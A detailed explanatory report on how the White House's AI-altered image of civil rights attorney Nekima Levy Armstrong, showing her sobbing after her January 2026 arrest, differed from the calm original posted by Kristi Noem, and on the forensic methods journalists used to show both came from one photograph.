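# How the White House's altered image of Nekima Levy Armstrong differed from the original photo

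## The arrest and the two posts of 22 January 2026

On the morning of 22 January 2026, the official White House account on X posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota civil rights attorney whom federal agents had just arrested. The picture shows her sobbing. Thirty-three minutes earlier, the account of Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, had posted the same scene, but with Levy Armstrong's face calm. Journalists and image analysts compared the two pictures within hours and found that the White House version was an altered copy of Noem's. Whoever altered it probably used AI, but no report so far identifies the person or the program.

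### The protest at Cities Church and the arrest

Levy Armstrong is a lawyer, an ordained minister and a former president of the Minneapolis branch of the NAACP, the national civil rights organization. *3 people involved in Minnesota church protest are arrested*, an Associated Press report (Durkin Richer and Dell'Orto, 2026), places her among the leaders of local protests after the killings of George Floyd, Philando Castile and Jamar Clark, all of which involved police. In January 2026 she was protesting against U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal immigration police. ICE was carrying out an operation in Minnesota, and early that month one of its officers had shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in Minneapolis.

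On Sunday 18 January Levy Armstrong and other protesters entered Cities Church, a Southern Baptist church in St. Paul, and interrupted the service with chants of "ICE out" and "Justice for Renee Good". One of the church's pastors, David Easterwood, also led the local ICE field office. Levy Armstrong said the protest was meant to draw attention to his two roles, according to MPR News' *The latest on ICE in Minnesota* (2026). Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder's *Civil Rights Activists Arrested After ICE Surveillance and Church Protest* (2026) says she arrived with a dozen activists and two journalists, and that Easterwood did not appear. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *UNITED STATES vs. Levy-Armstrong et al*, a web page about the criminal case, gives the group's size as about 40. It describes "a coordinated takeover-style attack" that forced the pastor to end the service and made congregants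 flee in fear.

Agents from the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations arrested Levy Armstrong on Thursday 22 January. Her husband, Marques Armstrong, told Sahan Journal that she had turned herself in. Agents also arrested Chauntyll Allen, a member of the St. Paul school board, and William Kelly, another protester. All three went to the Sherburne County jail that night. The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder reported that a judge ordered their release on Friday and called the Justice Department's evidence "simply speculative".

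Levy Armstrong was arrested on 22 January, when the attorney general announced that the arrest had happened minutes before. Some reports give a different date, perhaps because the search for her began earlier. The Spokesman-Recorder reports that agents were watching a hotel in the early hours of Tuesday 20 January, and that at about 3 a.m. they tackled a woman they mistook for Levy Armstrong. News From The States' *Federal agents arrested the wrong Black woman* (November 2026) identifies a woman whom agents detained by mistake, apparently in the same episode, as Satara Strong-Allen. She is about 15 years younger than Levy Armstrong and six inches shorter, and she suffered a concussion.

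### The charges and the state of the case

News reports also differ on the charge. Noem named section 241 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers conspiracies to threaten or intimidate people exercising a right. Other reports name the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, or FACE Act. Congress passed that law in 1994 in response to violent protests at abortion clinics, but it also protects people attending a religious service.

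Part of the confusion comes from statements attributed to Kash Patel, the FBI director. Legal Insurrection's *Feds Arrest Multiple Minnesota Agitators for Alleged Roles in Church Ambush* (2026), a post on a conservative blog, reports that Patel cited the FACE Act as the reason for Levy Armstrong's arrest. Durkin Richer and Dell'Orto report that he cited it for Allen's arrest. According to Sahan Journal, all three people arrested that day faced the same charge, conspiracy to deprive others of their constitutional rights, which fits section 241.

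The U.S. Department of Justice lists the indictment's first count as conspiracy against the right of religious freedom at a place of worship, under section 241. The second, under section 248 (the FACE Act), is injuring, intimidating and interfering with people exercising that right. FOX 9's *St. Paul anti-ICE church protest* calls the two laws the FACE Act and the KKK Act, the latter evidently meaning section 241. Neither count is a riot charge, although Noem and the White House both wrote of "church riots".

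At an early stage, the case had nine defendants, including former CNN anchor Don Lemon and local reporter Georgia Fort, who had both covered the protest as journalists. By November there were 38, and all had pleaded not guilty, according to MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026). The St. Paul city attorney, Irene Kao, declined in June to bring state charges, according to Biblical Recorder's *City attorney refuses to prosecute Cities Church protesters* (2026). In August a federal judge was examining how prosecutors had handled the grand jury, the panel that decides whether to indict, according to Tensley and Paul (2026), in *A Federal Judge Is Examining the Justice Department’s Case Against Don Lemon*.

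The federal court in St. Paul set aside four days in early November, the last on 10 November, for more than 60 motions. In one, the defence argues that the conduct alleged in the indictment would not amount to the crime charged even if prosecutors proved all of it. In another, it argues that the prosecution is selective or vindictive. Levy Armstrong called the charges "a clear targeted attack". The government has accused the defendants of trying to "micromanage" the prosecution.

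On 10 November Levy Armstrong's side added a filing about "The time for judgment has come", a sentence that the indictment attributes to her and treats as a threat. According to *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations* (Burris, 2026), the objection was that Jonathan Parnell, the pastor who led the service, had told the grand jury that she spoke of judgment beginning in the House of God, and that he recognized the words as scripture, from the First Letter of Peter. The charges against her were still pending then.

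### Three posts in 86 minutes

The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026), an Associated Press fact check, gives the sequence of events in Eastern time, one hour ahead of St. Paul.

Pam Bondi, then attorney general, announced the arrest at 9:28 a.m. in a post that the Washington Examiner (2026) reproduced. She wrote that agents had arrested Levy Armstrong in Minnesota "Minutes ago at my direction" and that Levy Armstrong "allegedly played a key role in organizing the coordinated attack on Cities Church". Bondi promised more updates and ended the post with "Listen loud and clear: WE DO NOT TOLERATE ATTACKS ON PLACES OF WORSHIP."

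Noem then posted the photo at 10:21 on her official account as secretary, @Sec_Noem. It shows Levy Armstrong with her arms behind her back. Behind her is a person with a badge around the neck and a pixelated face. *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest* (Thompson, 2026), a Lead Stories fact-check, transcribed the post's text. Noem credited the arrest to Homeland Security and FBI agents and, without Bondi's "allegedly", described Levy Armstrong as someone "who played a key role in orchestrating the Church Riots in St ...". Noem wrote, "She is being charged with a federal crime under 18 USC 241." She called religious freedom the bedrock of the country and added that "there is no first amendment right to obstruct someone from practicing their religion".

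Noem's post, which showed Levy Armstrong with a calm face, also served as the official word from the department that made the arrest. When reporters asked the Homeland Security press office to confirm the day's arrests, it emailed them a link to the post, according to Word&Way's *Minnesota Church Protest Leader Nekima Levy Armstrong Arrested, Say Federal Officials*.

The White House account published the altered image at 10:54. The caption above it repeated Bondi's line, "WE DO NOT TOLERATE ATTACKS ON PLACES OF WORSHIP." Text laid over the picture read "ARRESTED", followed by "FAR-LEFT AGITATOR NEKIMA LEVY ARMSTRONG FOR ORCHESTRATING CHURCH RIOTS IN MINNESOTA" and the White House's name. News reports use the word "caption" for either text. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026), for example, uses it for the words on the picture.

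The 33-minute interval is the difference between the two posts' clock times. The posts' identification numbers give a slightly more exact figure, because every X post's number encodes the moment of posting. These two numbers, which Thompson printed, correspond to 10:21:45 and 10:54:10 Eastern time, a gap of 32 minutes and 25 seconds. Anyone who started from the published photo had at most that long to alter it. Someone in the government with an earlier copy could have had longer.

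The White House post did not disclose that the picture was altered. Thompson found no disclaimer, and NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* describes a highly realistic image with no watermark or other sign of editing. That description covers only what a viewer could see. An AI tool can also leave a hidden watermark that only matching software can detect.

Karoline Leavitt, then White House press secretary, reposted the image, according to Blavity, and so did Vice President JD Vance, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. By that afternoon it had roughly 2.5 million views on X, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. When reporters asked whether the image had been altered, the White House did not answer and pointed them to an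 official's post about "memes".

The Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder reports that Bondi announced the arrests "with AI-generated photos". That seems to be an understandable mix-up, since the White House caption used Bondi's sentence. Fact checks by the Associated Press and Lead Stories both trace the crying picture to the White House account.

Noem, Bondi and Leavitt have all since left the jobs they held that day. President Trump removed Noem in March, effective 31 March, and chose Senator Markwayne Mullin of Oklahoma to replace her (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Replaces Noem as Homeland Chief After Rocky Tenure*, 2026). Noem then became a special envoy but no longer held that post by mid-October (CBS News, *Kristi Noem no longer serving as Trump envoy*). Trump announced Bondi's departure on 2 April and made her deputy, Todd Blanche, acting attorney general (Axios, *Attorney General Pam Bondi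 pushed out*, 2026). Leavitt was set to leave at the end of August and become an informal outside adviser (Lee, *Karoline Leavitt’s Most Memorable Moments as White House Press Secretary*, 2026).

### What "original photo" means

Fact-checkers call the picture on Noem's account the original photo. It is the earliest published version, but somebody had already blurred the agent's face before the account posted it at 10:21.

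No known report on the affair mentions access to the original file that the phone or camera saved at the moment of the arrest, and Noem's text does not name a photographer. Outsiders can therefore compare only the two published pictures, and cannot tell whether anyone cropped the photo, adjusted its brightness or changed something else before Noem's account published it.

The evidence suggests that nobody edited tears out of Noem's version. Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest for more than seven minutes, and Brook and Raza reported that she does not appear to cry at any point in the video. The missing camera file leaves such an edit possible in principle, but it does not put her calm face in doubt.

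## What was changed in the picture and what was left alone

The original photo and the altered image differ mostly in Levy Armstrong's face. Both show her with her arms behind her back and the agent behind her. In the altered image she is sobbing and her lipstick is gone, and several outlets and her lawyer say her skin is darker. The altered image also has text over it.

### The face

In the original photo, Levy Armstrong's mouth is closed and she is not crying. Thompson described her as composed and expressionless, and AFP's *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) calls her "calm and expressionless". *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested*, from the photography news site PetaPixel, describes "detachment and defiance" in her face, and Harrison Dupré's *White House Uses AI to Alter Protester's Face So That She's Sobbing*, from the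 technology site Futurism, describes her pose as stoic. Defiance is an interpretation, and another viewer might see only tiredness.

Whoever altered the image changed Levy Armstrong's whole expression as well as adding tears. Her face is calm in the original photo, but in the altered version her mouth is open, her brows are furrowed and tears stream down her cheeks.

To open Levy Armstrong's closed mouth, the editor or the software had to invent the inside of it, which the original photo doesn't show, and redraw the lips around it. A smaller difference, which Harrison Dupré pointed out, is that she wears bright pink lipstick in the original and none in the altered image. The lipstick may have disappeared when the lips were redrawn, or somebody may have removed it on purpose, since bare lips suit a picture of a person losing her composure.

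The New York Times described Levy Armstrong's hair in the altered image as disheveled. Thompson, Harrison Dupré and the Associated Press fact check do not mention her hair, so this difference is much less well supported than the tears. Harrison Dupré wrote that the two pictures were the same apart from the crying face and the missing lipstick, so she either overlooked the hair and the skin tone or did not think they had changed.

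### The text, the agent and the room

The added text, with "ARRESTED" in large letters, is the only change that nobody could mistake for part of the photograph. The letters cover part of the scene, so comparing the two pictures cannot show whether that part was changed.

The agent and the room look the same in both versions. The Associated Press fact check in The Journal notes that the badge around the agent's neck and the lights shining through a curtain to the left of Levy Armstrong's head are in the same positions. Thompson found no change in the agent's body, the background or the pixelated blur over the agent's face. Harrison Dupré added that Levy Armstrong's body is in the same position. These matches are the main evidence that both pictures came from one photograph.

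"The same" here means the same to the eye. Social media sites usually re-encode uploaded pictures, saving them again in compressed form and slightly changing their pixel values. Some AI editing tools also produce a completely new picture even when the user asks to change only one part. The pixel values in the two files could therefore differ everywhere, even where the badge and the curtain look identical.

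### Reports of darker skin

Most news outlets were more cautious about the skin tone than about the tears. The Guardian reported that Levy Armstrong appears to have darker skin in the White House version. PetaPixel repeated this and credited the Guardian. According to Jezebel's *White House Digitally Alters Photo of Civil Rights Attorney*, the altered photo "seems to have darkened" her skin tone. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that her face "appears to have been darkened".

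The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, stated as fact that the alteration darkened Levy Armstrong's skin. It pointed readers to a slider on the Guardian's site for comparing the two pictures, though readers using it still have to judge the skin by eye.

Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, also treated the darkening as fact. At the start of February 2026, he asked the court to lift the conditions of her release, which required her to get permission to travel to other states or countries and barred her from having a gun at home. He argued that the court had put no such restrictions on the co-defendants released on 30 January, and he cited the White House picture as one example of the government's bad faith. In the motion, he described a photo altered "to make it falsely appear that she was crying and making her face darker". The New Republic's *White House’s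 AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court* quotes the motion, and Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake* quotes it at greater length. Kushner was arguing for a client, and he did not specify in that sentence how much her face was darkened.

The fact checks by Thompson and the Associated Press do not discuss skin tone, but this is only weak evidence against the claim. Their purpose was to establish whether Levy Armstrong had cried, which did not require examining the color of her skin.

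The table below lists the changes, roughly in order of how well the reports support them, and then the parts that look the same.

| Part of the picture | Original photo | Altered image | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Calm, mouth closed, no tears | Sobbing, mouth open, brows furrowed, tears on the cheeks | Every outlet that compared the two, with Thompson giving the most detail |
| Text | None | "ARRESTED" and a description of Levy Armstrong | Thompson, Harrison Dupré, The Philadelphia Inquirer |
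| Skin | Lighter | Darker | As an appearance: the Guardian, Jezebel, The Philadelphia Inquirer. As fact: EFF, Kushner |
| Lips | Bright pink lipstick | Lipstick gone | Harrison Dupré |
| Hair | Not described | Disheveled | The New York Times |
| Her pose | Arms behind her back | Same | Harrison Dupré |
| Agent | Badge around the neck, pixelated face | Same | Thompson, The Journal |
| Background | Curtain with lights shining through | Same | Thompson, The Journal |

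The bright pink lipstick ranks low only because few people wrote about it. Anyone can see at a glance whether it is there. The darkening of her skin was reported more often but is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree, and none of the outlets that reported it published a measurement.

### How to measure the skin tone

People are poor at judging brightness by eye because a surface looks lighter or darker depending on what surrounds it. In the checker-shadow illusion, published by the vision scientist Edward Adelson in 1995, two squares of the same gray look like quite different shades. The effect should be weaker here because Levy Armstrong's face has the same room around it in both pictures. Still, several people who agree that one face is darker could all be making the same mistake.

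Measuring the difference would take only the two files and an ordinary image editor. A digital picture usually stores each pixel as three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. A common formula combines them into a single brightness value:

brightness = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

To compare skin brightness, a tester would download both pictures from the posts, since a screenshot can alter the image, and scale them to the same size. The tester would then mark the same patch of skin in each picture and average the brightness of its pixels. Green counts most toward a pixel's brightness because the human eye is most sensitive to it.

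That average is not enough, because the whole picture might have become darker. The test therefore also needs control patches, taken from parts of the scene that an editor had little reason to touch, such as the agent's clothing and the wall. They should lie well away from the added text, because designers often put a shadow or a dark band behind lettering to make it readable. The useful figure is the change in the face minus the average change in the controls:

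net change = (face after − face before) − (controls after − controls before)

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how two different kinds of change would look.

| Patch (invented brightness values) | Original photo | If only the face became darker | If the whole picture became darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 118 | 97 | 108 |
| Agent's clothing | 62 | 61 | 52 |
| Wall | 171 | 172 | 161 |
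| Net change in the face | | −21 | 0 |

If only the face becomes darker, its brightness might fall by 21 while the clothing loses 1 and the wall gains 1. The changes in the clothing and wall, the two controls, cancel out, leaving a net change of −21. If the whole picture becomes darker, every patch might lose 10, and subtracting the controls' change from the face's leaves zero. The face is still darker, and a viewer might notice, but the change isn't specific to the skin. Software can cause a uniform shift like this when it re-encodes a picture and handles its brightness settings differently.

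Ordinary compression moves individual pixels up or down by only a few levels, and these errors largely cancel out when the test averages a patch of several hundred pixels. A drop of 21 levels in the face, while the controls stayed steady, would be far too large for compression to explain.

Some changes scale brightness instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Suppose software made every pixel 10% darker. The invented face would then fall from 118 to about 106, the clothing from 62 to 56 and the wall from 171 to 154. The face loses 12 and the controls lose an average of 11.5, so the net change is close to zero, as it should be. This works because one control is darker than the face and the other is lighter. With the clothing as the only control, the face would wrongly appear to have darkened by an extra 6.

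The changed expression is a further difficulty because it also changes the shading of the face. Furrowed brows cast shadows and create creases. An open mouth is mostly dark inside and stretches the cheeks, so light hits them at a different angle. Wet skin, meanwhile, reflects bright spots. The changes in shading alone could lower an average over the whole face, even if the editing left the skin color as it was.

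The best patches to compare are therefore those that crying barely moves, such as an ear or the side of the neck, if the picture shows them clearly. If those patches are darker in the altered image and the controls haven't changed, the skin itself became darker. But if only the cheeks and the area around the eyes are darker, the new expression would be enough to explain it.

Without such a measurement, the darkening of her skin is likely but less certain than the tears. Several outlets reported it, and none that discussed her skin said it looked the same.

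### The image as racial caricature

Levy Armstrong saw the picture after her release on Friday 23 January. In IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*, she calls it grotesque and says, "They darkened my skin, exaggerated my features, and had me looking hysterical". She compares it to racist propaganda from the Jim Crow era, the decades of legal racial segregation in the American South that lasted into the 1960s. Cartoons, postcards and advertisements of that period often gave Black people very dark skin and oversized mouths, so on her reading the changes to her skin tone and mouth are part of the same caricature.

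She also compared the image to the way enslaved people's bodies were mutilated to warn others not to revolt, according to IBTimes UK. This second comparison is more about the picture's purpose than its appearance. In it, the post humiliates her as a warning to other protesters.

EFF likewise placed the picture in a history of racist propaganda that it said includes Nazi cartoons of Jewish people and American wartime cartoons of Japanese people. Its closest parallel is a 1994 Time magazine cover that artificially darkened a police photo of O.J. Simpson, the former football star then accused of murder. Newsweek ran the same photo that week without darkening it, so anyone at a newsstand could see the difference. Noem's post similarly let people compare the White House image with the original. EFF argued that without her post, the public might never have learned what the arrest really looked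 like.

Time's managing editor, James Gaines, replied in 1994 that neither the magazine nor the artist had intended any racial implication. Many critics were unmoved, since the cover looked the same whatever the artist had meant. Levy Armstrong's comparison of the altered image to Jim Crow caricatures doesn't depend on intent either, because a viewer who knows those caricatures can see a resemblance without knowing how the image was made.

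### Whether anyone asked for darker skin

EFF went further, writing that the only reason to darken an arrested person's skin would be to reinforce colorist stereotypes and stir up racial prejudice. Colorism is prejudice against people with darker skin, including among people of the same race. EFF's argument is reasonable if somebody chose to darken Levy Armstrong's skin, because a darker face does not make the tears more convincing. But the reports do not establish that anyone made that choice.

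The person who made the image may have asked an AI tool for darker skin, or darkened the face by hand. Or they may have asked only for tears, and the tool may have changed the skin tone while redrawing the face. The missing lipstick makes that more plausible, since it may also be a change that nobody requested.

Researchers could help determine whether the darker skin was accidental or requested by giving the original photo to an AI tool many times, asking only for a crying face, and measuring the skin in each result with the same control patches. If the skin regularly came out darker, an accident would be plausible, but if it rarely did, a deliberate request would look more likely. The result would apply only to the tools they tried, and nobody has publicly identified the tool used to make the White House image.

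Some of the criticism applies whatever happened to the skin. In a statement that EFF quoted, the National Press Photographers Association objected to altering editorial content "for any purpose that misrepresents subjects or events". The false tears alone break that rule. White House staff could also have corrected an accidental change before posting their version, since Noem's photo had been public for half an hour and they could have compared the two faces.

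## How journalists showed that both pictures came from one photograph

A calm picture and a tearful picture of the same arrest could in principle both be unedited. Phones and cameras often take several frames in a row. If Levy Armstrong had briefly broken down while agents led her away, Noem's staff might have picked a frame from before that moment and the White House a frame from after it.

Before fact-checkers could call the tearful White House picture altered, they had to rule out that it was a second frame. NOTUS found that the change is apparent only beside the version that Homeland Security had posted, so fact-checkers compared the two. They looked at the parts of the scene unrelated to Levy Armstrong's expression, because those would have moved between frames.

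*EviScene* (2026) describes an AI system for checking images whose instructions include the same distinction. When the system finds a possible reference picture through a search, an AI model must first decide whether the two pictures come from the same original capture. It must treat cropping, resizing and compression as harmless unless they clearly alter the facts, and count only visible additions, removals or modifications as evidence of editing. The tears, the missing lipstick and the changed expression would count as such evidence only if both pictures came from one capture, since a person's expression can change between two separate photos without any editing.

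### Four comparisons of the same two pictures

The Guardian laid one picture over the other and found that the agents line up exactly. A bystander and the agent's arm are also in the same place. The bystander's position is especially useful evidence. Levy Armstrong and the agent were moving together, so they might have stayed roughly the same distance apart for a second or two, but the bystander had no reason to move with them.

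The Guardian also published the slider that EFF recommended to its readers. The slider places both pictures in the same frame, with one showing to the left of a movable line and the other to the right. Readers can drag the line across the agent's arm to see whether the arm's edges line up between the two pictures.

The Associated Press matched individual details in the two pictures. Its fact check in The Journal concluded from the badge and the lights through the curtain that the pictures "are not simply photos taken at different times". These details are good evidence because movement would have changed them. A badge hanging from a neck swings when its wearer walks, and the lights would have appeared in a different position beside Levy Armstrong's head if she or the photographer had taken a step.

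Thompson used InVID-WeVerify, a browser plugin for journalists who check online images and videos, to make an animated GIF for Lead Stories that switches between the two pictures. Bellingcat's *InVID*, a page in the investigative group's guide to research tools, describes the plugin's CheckGIF function, which compares an original picture with a tampered one, even if the tampered one is cropped, and produces a GIF that highlights the differences. Only registered users can run it. The guide warns against treating the plugin's automated results as definitive proof, but readers of a GIF like Thompson's don't have to trust a score, because they can see the face change while the agent and the room stay still.

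Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, made his own overlay for the Washington Post and concluded that the White House's picture had been manipulated, according to the Post's report in the Daily Herald. The report does not describe how he aligned the pictures or how closely they matched. It also leaves open whether the editor used AI or ordinary photo-editing software, since either could produce matching positions.

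All four comparisons used the same two published pictures, so they are not four separate records of the arrest. Their agreement still makes it unlikely that any one newsroom made a mistake. Anyone can download the pictures and repeat the test.

### How an overlay works

The first step is to match the pictures' scale and crop, which may differ between copies. If two lights behind the curtain are 400 pixels apart in one picture and 500 in the other, for example, the tester shrinks the second picture to 80% of its size to make the distances equal. The tester also trims any part of the scene that only one picture includes.

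Next, the tester slides one picture over the other until the two lights coincide, rotating it slightly if necessary. Resizing, rotating and sliding can make any two points in one picture fall on any two points in another, so the matching lights are not evidence by themselves. If other points, such as the badge, the agent's elbow and the bystander, also coincide without further adjustment, the pictures share the same layout. It is best to align the pictures on the room and then check the people, because the room would be in the same place even in two different frames.

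Software can do this with many more points. *PromptForge-350k* (2026), which presents a large collection of AI-edited pictures, describes one procedure for aligning each edited picture with its original:

1. A program called ORB picks 1,000 distinctive spots, or keypoints, in each picture. It describes the surroundings of each spot with a code of 32 bytes, which is 256 ones and zeros.
2. A second program pairs spots whose codes differ in the fewest places. It discards a pair if the best candidate is not clearly better than the runner-up, with 0.75 as the highest permitted ratio between their distances. A best match that differs in 30 places passes if the next best differs in 60, since 30/60 is 0.5. It fails if the best differs in 50, since 50/60 is about 0.83.
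3. A method called RANSAC tries many possible alignments and keeps the one that the largest number of pairs fit.
4. The software refines that alignment using only the pairs that fit it.

The third step is useful here because spots on a redrawn mouth may have no true match in the original, or may match the wrong one. RANSAC discards these false matches, so the changed face does not distort the alignment of the rest of the picture.

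Once the pictures are aligned, the tester can switch quickly back and forth between them, as Thompson's GIF does. Astronomers have used this method since the early twentieth century, with a device called a blink comparator that switched between two photographs of the same patch of sky. The stars stayed still, and anything that had moved appeared to jump.

The alternative is to subtract one picture from the other, pixel by pixel:

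difference = | brightness in the first picture − brightness in the second |

Subtracting one picture from the other produces a new picture that is black where the two agree and brighter where they differ. Subtraction picks up changes too faint to see, including harmless ones from compression. JPEG compression divides a picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail in each. Two copies of an unedited photograph that were compressed differently will usually leave a faint speckle, often strongest beside sharp edges.

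The invented values below compare that speckle with an edit and with a third effect that a careless tester could mistake for an edit. Each cell gives the brightness of four neighboring pixels.

| Part of the scene (invented values) | First picture | Second picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtain, saved again but not edited | 171, 172, 170, 168 | 172, 170, 171, 167 | 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| Cheek with a tear added | 118, 117, 119, 120 | 104, 168, 181, 109 | 14, 51, 62, 11 |
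| Edge of the badge, one pixel out of line | 60, 60, 190, 190 | 60, 190, 190, 190 | 0, 130, 0, 0 |

The largest number in the table comes from the badge, which nobody edited. A small alignment error puts dark pixels on top of light ones along an edge, producing a large difference there, but the resulting line is thin, like those around other objects across the picture. An edit leaves a solid patch in the shape of whatever the editor changed, such as a mouth or the track of a tear.

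Some AI tools make this contrast less clear by redrawing the whole picture. *From Masks to Pixels and Meaning* (2026), which presents a test set of tampered images, aligns each AI-edited picture with its original and counts the pixels that changed. It discards pairs with fewer than 2,480 changed pixels, because the edit is usually negligible, and pairs with more than 184,500, because the tool has often repainted everything. Those limits suit that collection but do not apply to photographs of other sizes.

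If a tool repainted Levy Armstrong's picture in that way, subtracting one image from the other would be less useful, but switching quickly between them would still show the badge and the arm in the same places, provided the tool had kept the layout. The published comparisons relied on position, so they work whether or not the background pixels are identical.

### Why two frames would not coincide

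People can move out of line in a fraction of a second. Suppose a head 23 centimeters tall spans 300 pixels, or about 13 pixels per centimeter. These figures are assumed, not measured from the real photo. Someone crossing the frame at a slow walk of 1 meter per second moves about 3.3 centimeters in a thirtieth of a second, a common interval between video frames. That movement shifts them about 43 pixels in the picture.

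3.3 cm × (300 pixels ÷ 23 cm) ≈ 43 pixels

Nobody goes from a closed mouth to open sobbing, with tears already running down both cheeks, in a thirtieth of a second, so the next table includes longer gaps. It also covers the case of someone who is barely moving, such as a person who has stopped and is shifting their weight.

| Time between the frames | Shift at 1 meter a second | Shift at 5 centimeters a second |
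|---|---|---|
| 1/30 second | 43 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 1/4 second | 326 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 1 second | 1,304 pixels | 65 pixels |

Viewers of a blinking GIF could easily miss a shift of two pixels, but not one of 65 pixels, which is more than a fifth of the height of the head. After a second at walking pace, the person could have left the picture.

The calculation assumes movement across the frame. Harrison Dupré describes an agent escorting Levy Armstrong through an office space, and they may have been walking toward the camera. If so, they would look larger in each successive frame. A person 3 meters away who comes 1 meter closer appears one and a half times as tall, while the curtain behind stays the same size. A tester could shrink the second picture until the people matched, but the curtain would then be too small.

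The camera would probably have moved as well. If the photographer's hand shifts 1 centimeter to the side, a person 3 meters away appears to move 13 pixels under the same assumptions, while a curtain 6 meters away appears to move about 6.5 pixels. Sliding the whole picture can correct one of these shifts but not both. This effect, called parallax, would remain even if everyone in the room had stood still.

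For two separate frames to match to within a pixel, the agent, the bystander, the badge and the camera could each have moved no more than about a millimeter while Levy Armstrong's face changed completely. The newsrooms did not report measuring the match in pixels, but the pictures visibly match in so many places that they are very unlikely to be two separate frames.

The overlay doesn't rule out that somebody took a tearful face from another genuine photograph of the arrest and pasted it onto this one, because the agent and the room would still line up. The White House image would then still be a composite that misrepresents the moment in the photograph, but the tears would have been real. The missing lipstick counts against this, since it would have had to disappear between the two photographs. Witness accounts and video of the arrest provide more direct evidence.

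### Which version came first

Showing that both pictures came from one photograph does not establish which face is real. Subtracting one picture from the other gives the same differences in either order. An editor could have added tears to a calm face or removed them from a crying one, and the agent would line up perfectly either way. The two published pictures could also have been made separately from the original camera file, which is missing.

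Researchers have tried to work out the order of editing from the pictures themselves. This field is called image phylogeny, after the family trees biologists draw for species. *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (2018) describes an early method by Dias and colleagues. The method scores how poorly each picture in a set of near-duplicates matches each of the others, then builds the most probable tree from those scores.

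The software compares two pictures by adjusting one to resemble the other and then measuring the remaining differences. The score can differ depending on which picture is adjusted, because some changes are easier to imitate than to undo. For example, a program can shrink a large photograph to match a small copy, but it cannot recover the lost detail by enlarging the copy. If adjusting the first picture gives a good match and adjusting the second gives a poor one, that suggests the second was made from the first.

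*Face Phylogeny Tree Using Basis Functions* (2020) adapts the idea to photographs of faces. Its software models the change in light and color needed to turn each picture into the other, then compares both results with examples in which the researchers already knew which picture was the original. The method works for changes such as brightness and contrast. It would not transfer easily to Levy Armstrong's picture, because opening a closed mouth and adding tears is a different kind of change.

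*U-Phylogeny* (2017) warns that the usual way of working out which picture came from which fails when real edits are complex or do not leave the expected asymmetry, especially when an editor combines several pictures. It instead maps which pictures are related, without trying to establish their order. Overlays similarly gave good evidence that the two pictures were related, but journalists needed something else to establish which came first.

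The Intercept looked for the earliest online copies of both versions using several reverse image search tools, which take a picture as the query and find pages with matching copies. According to its article *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), the searches traced the calm version to two posts by Noem and found that the tearful version appeared first on the White House account. These results agree with the posting times and make it unlikely that the White House had picked up a meme already circulating online.

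But search tools can find only what they have indexed, so they would miss a picture in a private message or on a government computer, and perhaps a public post that somebody quickly deleted. The version published first also isn't necessarily the original. If someone at Homeland Security had removed real tears before Noem posted the photo, and the White House had then posted the version with tears, the searches would have given the same results.

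Thompson found that the blur over the agent's face was unchanged in the White House version. Software pixelates a face by dividing the area into square blocks and filling each block with a single color, usually the average of its pixels. In a second frame, the agent's head would have been in a slightly different position and the blocks would have had different colors, so the unchanged blur is more evidence that both pictures came from one photograph.

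The matching blur also suggests that somebody hid the agent's face before the two versions diverged. If two people had each pixelated an unblurred copy, they would have had to choose the same area, block size and starting point for the blocks. With 16-by-16-pixel blocks, there are 256 possible starting points. The blur does not completely rule out separate edits, though, because the same software with the same settings could produce a match, particularly if it always starts from the corner of the picture.

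The blur does not prove that the White House took its picture from Noem's post, because Homeland Security could have sent the same pixelated file to both offices before either account posted anything. It also does not prove that the calm face came first, since an editor could have pixelated the agent in a tearful photograph and then removed the tears.

The added text is slightly better evidence of which picture came first. Anyone can add "ARRESTED" to a photograph, but to turn the White House graphic into Noem's text-free picture, an editor would have had to remove the letters and invent what was beneath them. Noem's version is therefore unlikely to have come from the finished graphic, though it could have come from an earlier tearful picture without text, if one existed.

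No report has included such a picture. If Noem's office had removed real tears, Homeland Security would also have made a woman it was accusing of a federal crime look more composed, for no obvious reason. The strongest evidence against this idea is the video of the arrest, which Levy Armstrong released the day after the posts, as Fortune (2026) reported.

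## What the arrest video, witnesses and the White House's reply added

### The video and the people at the arrest

Marques Armstrong, Levy Armstrong's husband, filmed the arrest for more than seven minutes. Brook and Raza reported for the Associated Press that the video shows several federal agents approaching his wife, handcuffing her and leading her into a government vehicle. She asks the agents to treat her with dignity and respect, and tells them that the arrest is "a significant abuse of power". They found no point in the video at which she appeared to cry. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026) also describes her as collected in the footage.

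One of the agents seemed to be recording too, with a phone. Levy Armstrong asked why and asked the agent to stop. "It's not going to be on Twitter," the agent answered, adding that the agents did not want to create "a false narrative". Noem's account posted a photo of the arrest on X, formerly Twitter, that same morning. No report establishes that the photo came from this agent's phone, so a colleague may have supplied it.

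The agent's phone is also relevant to whether Levy Armstrong was really sobbing. If the government had footage of her sobbing, officials could have silenced their critics by releasing it, but no known report mentions them doing so.

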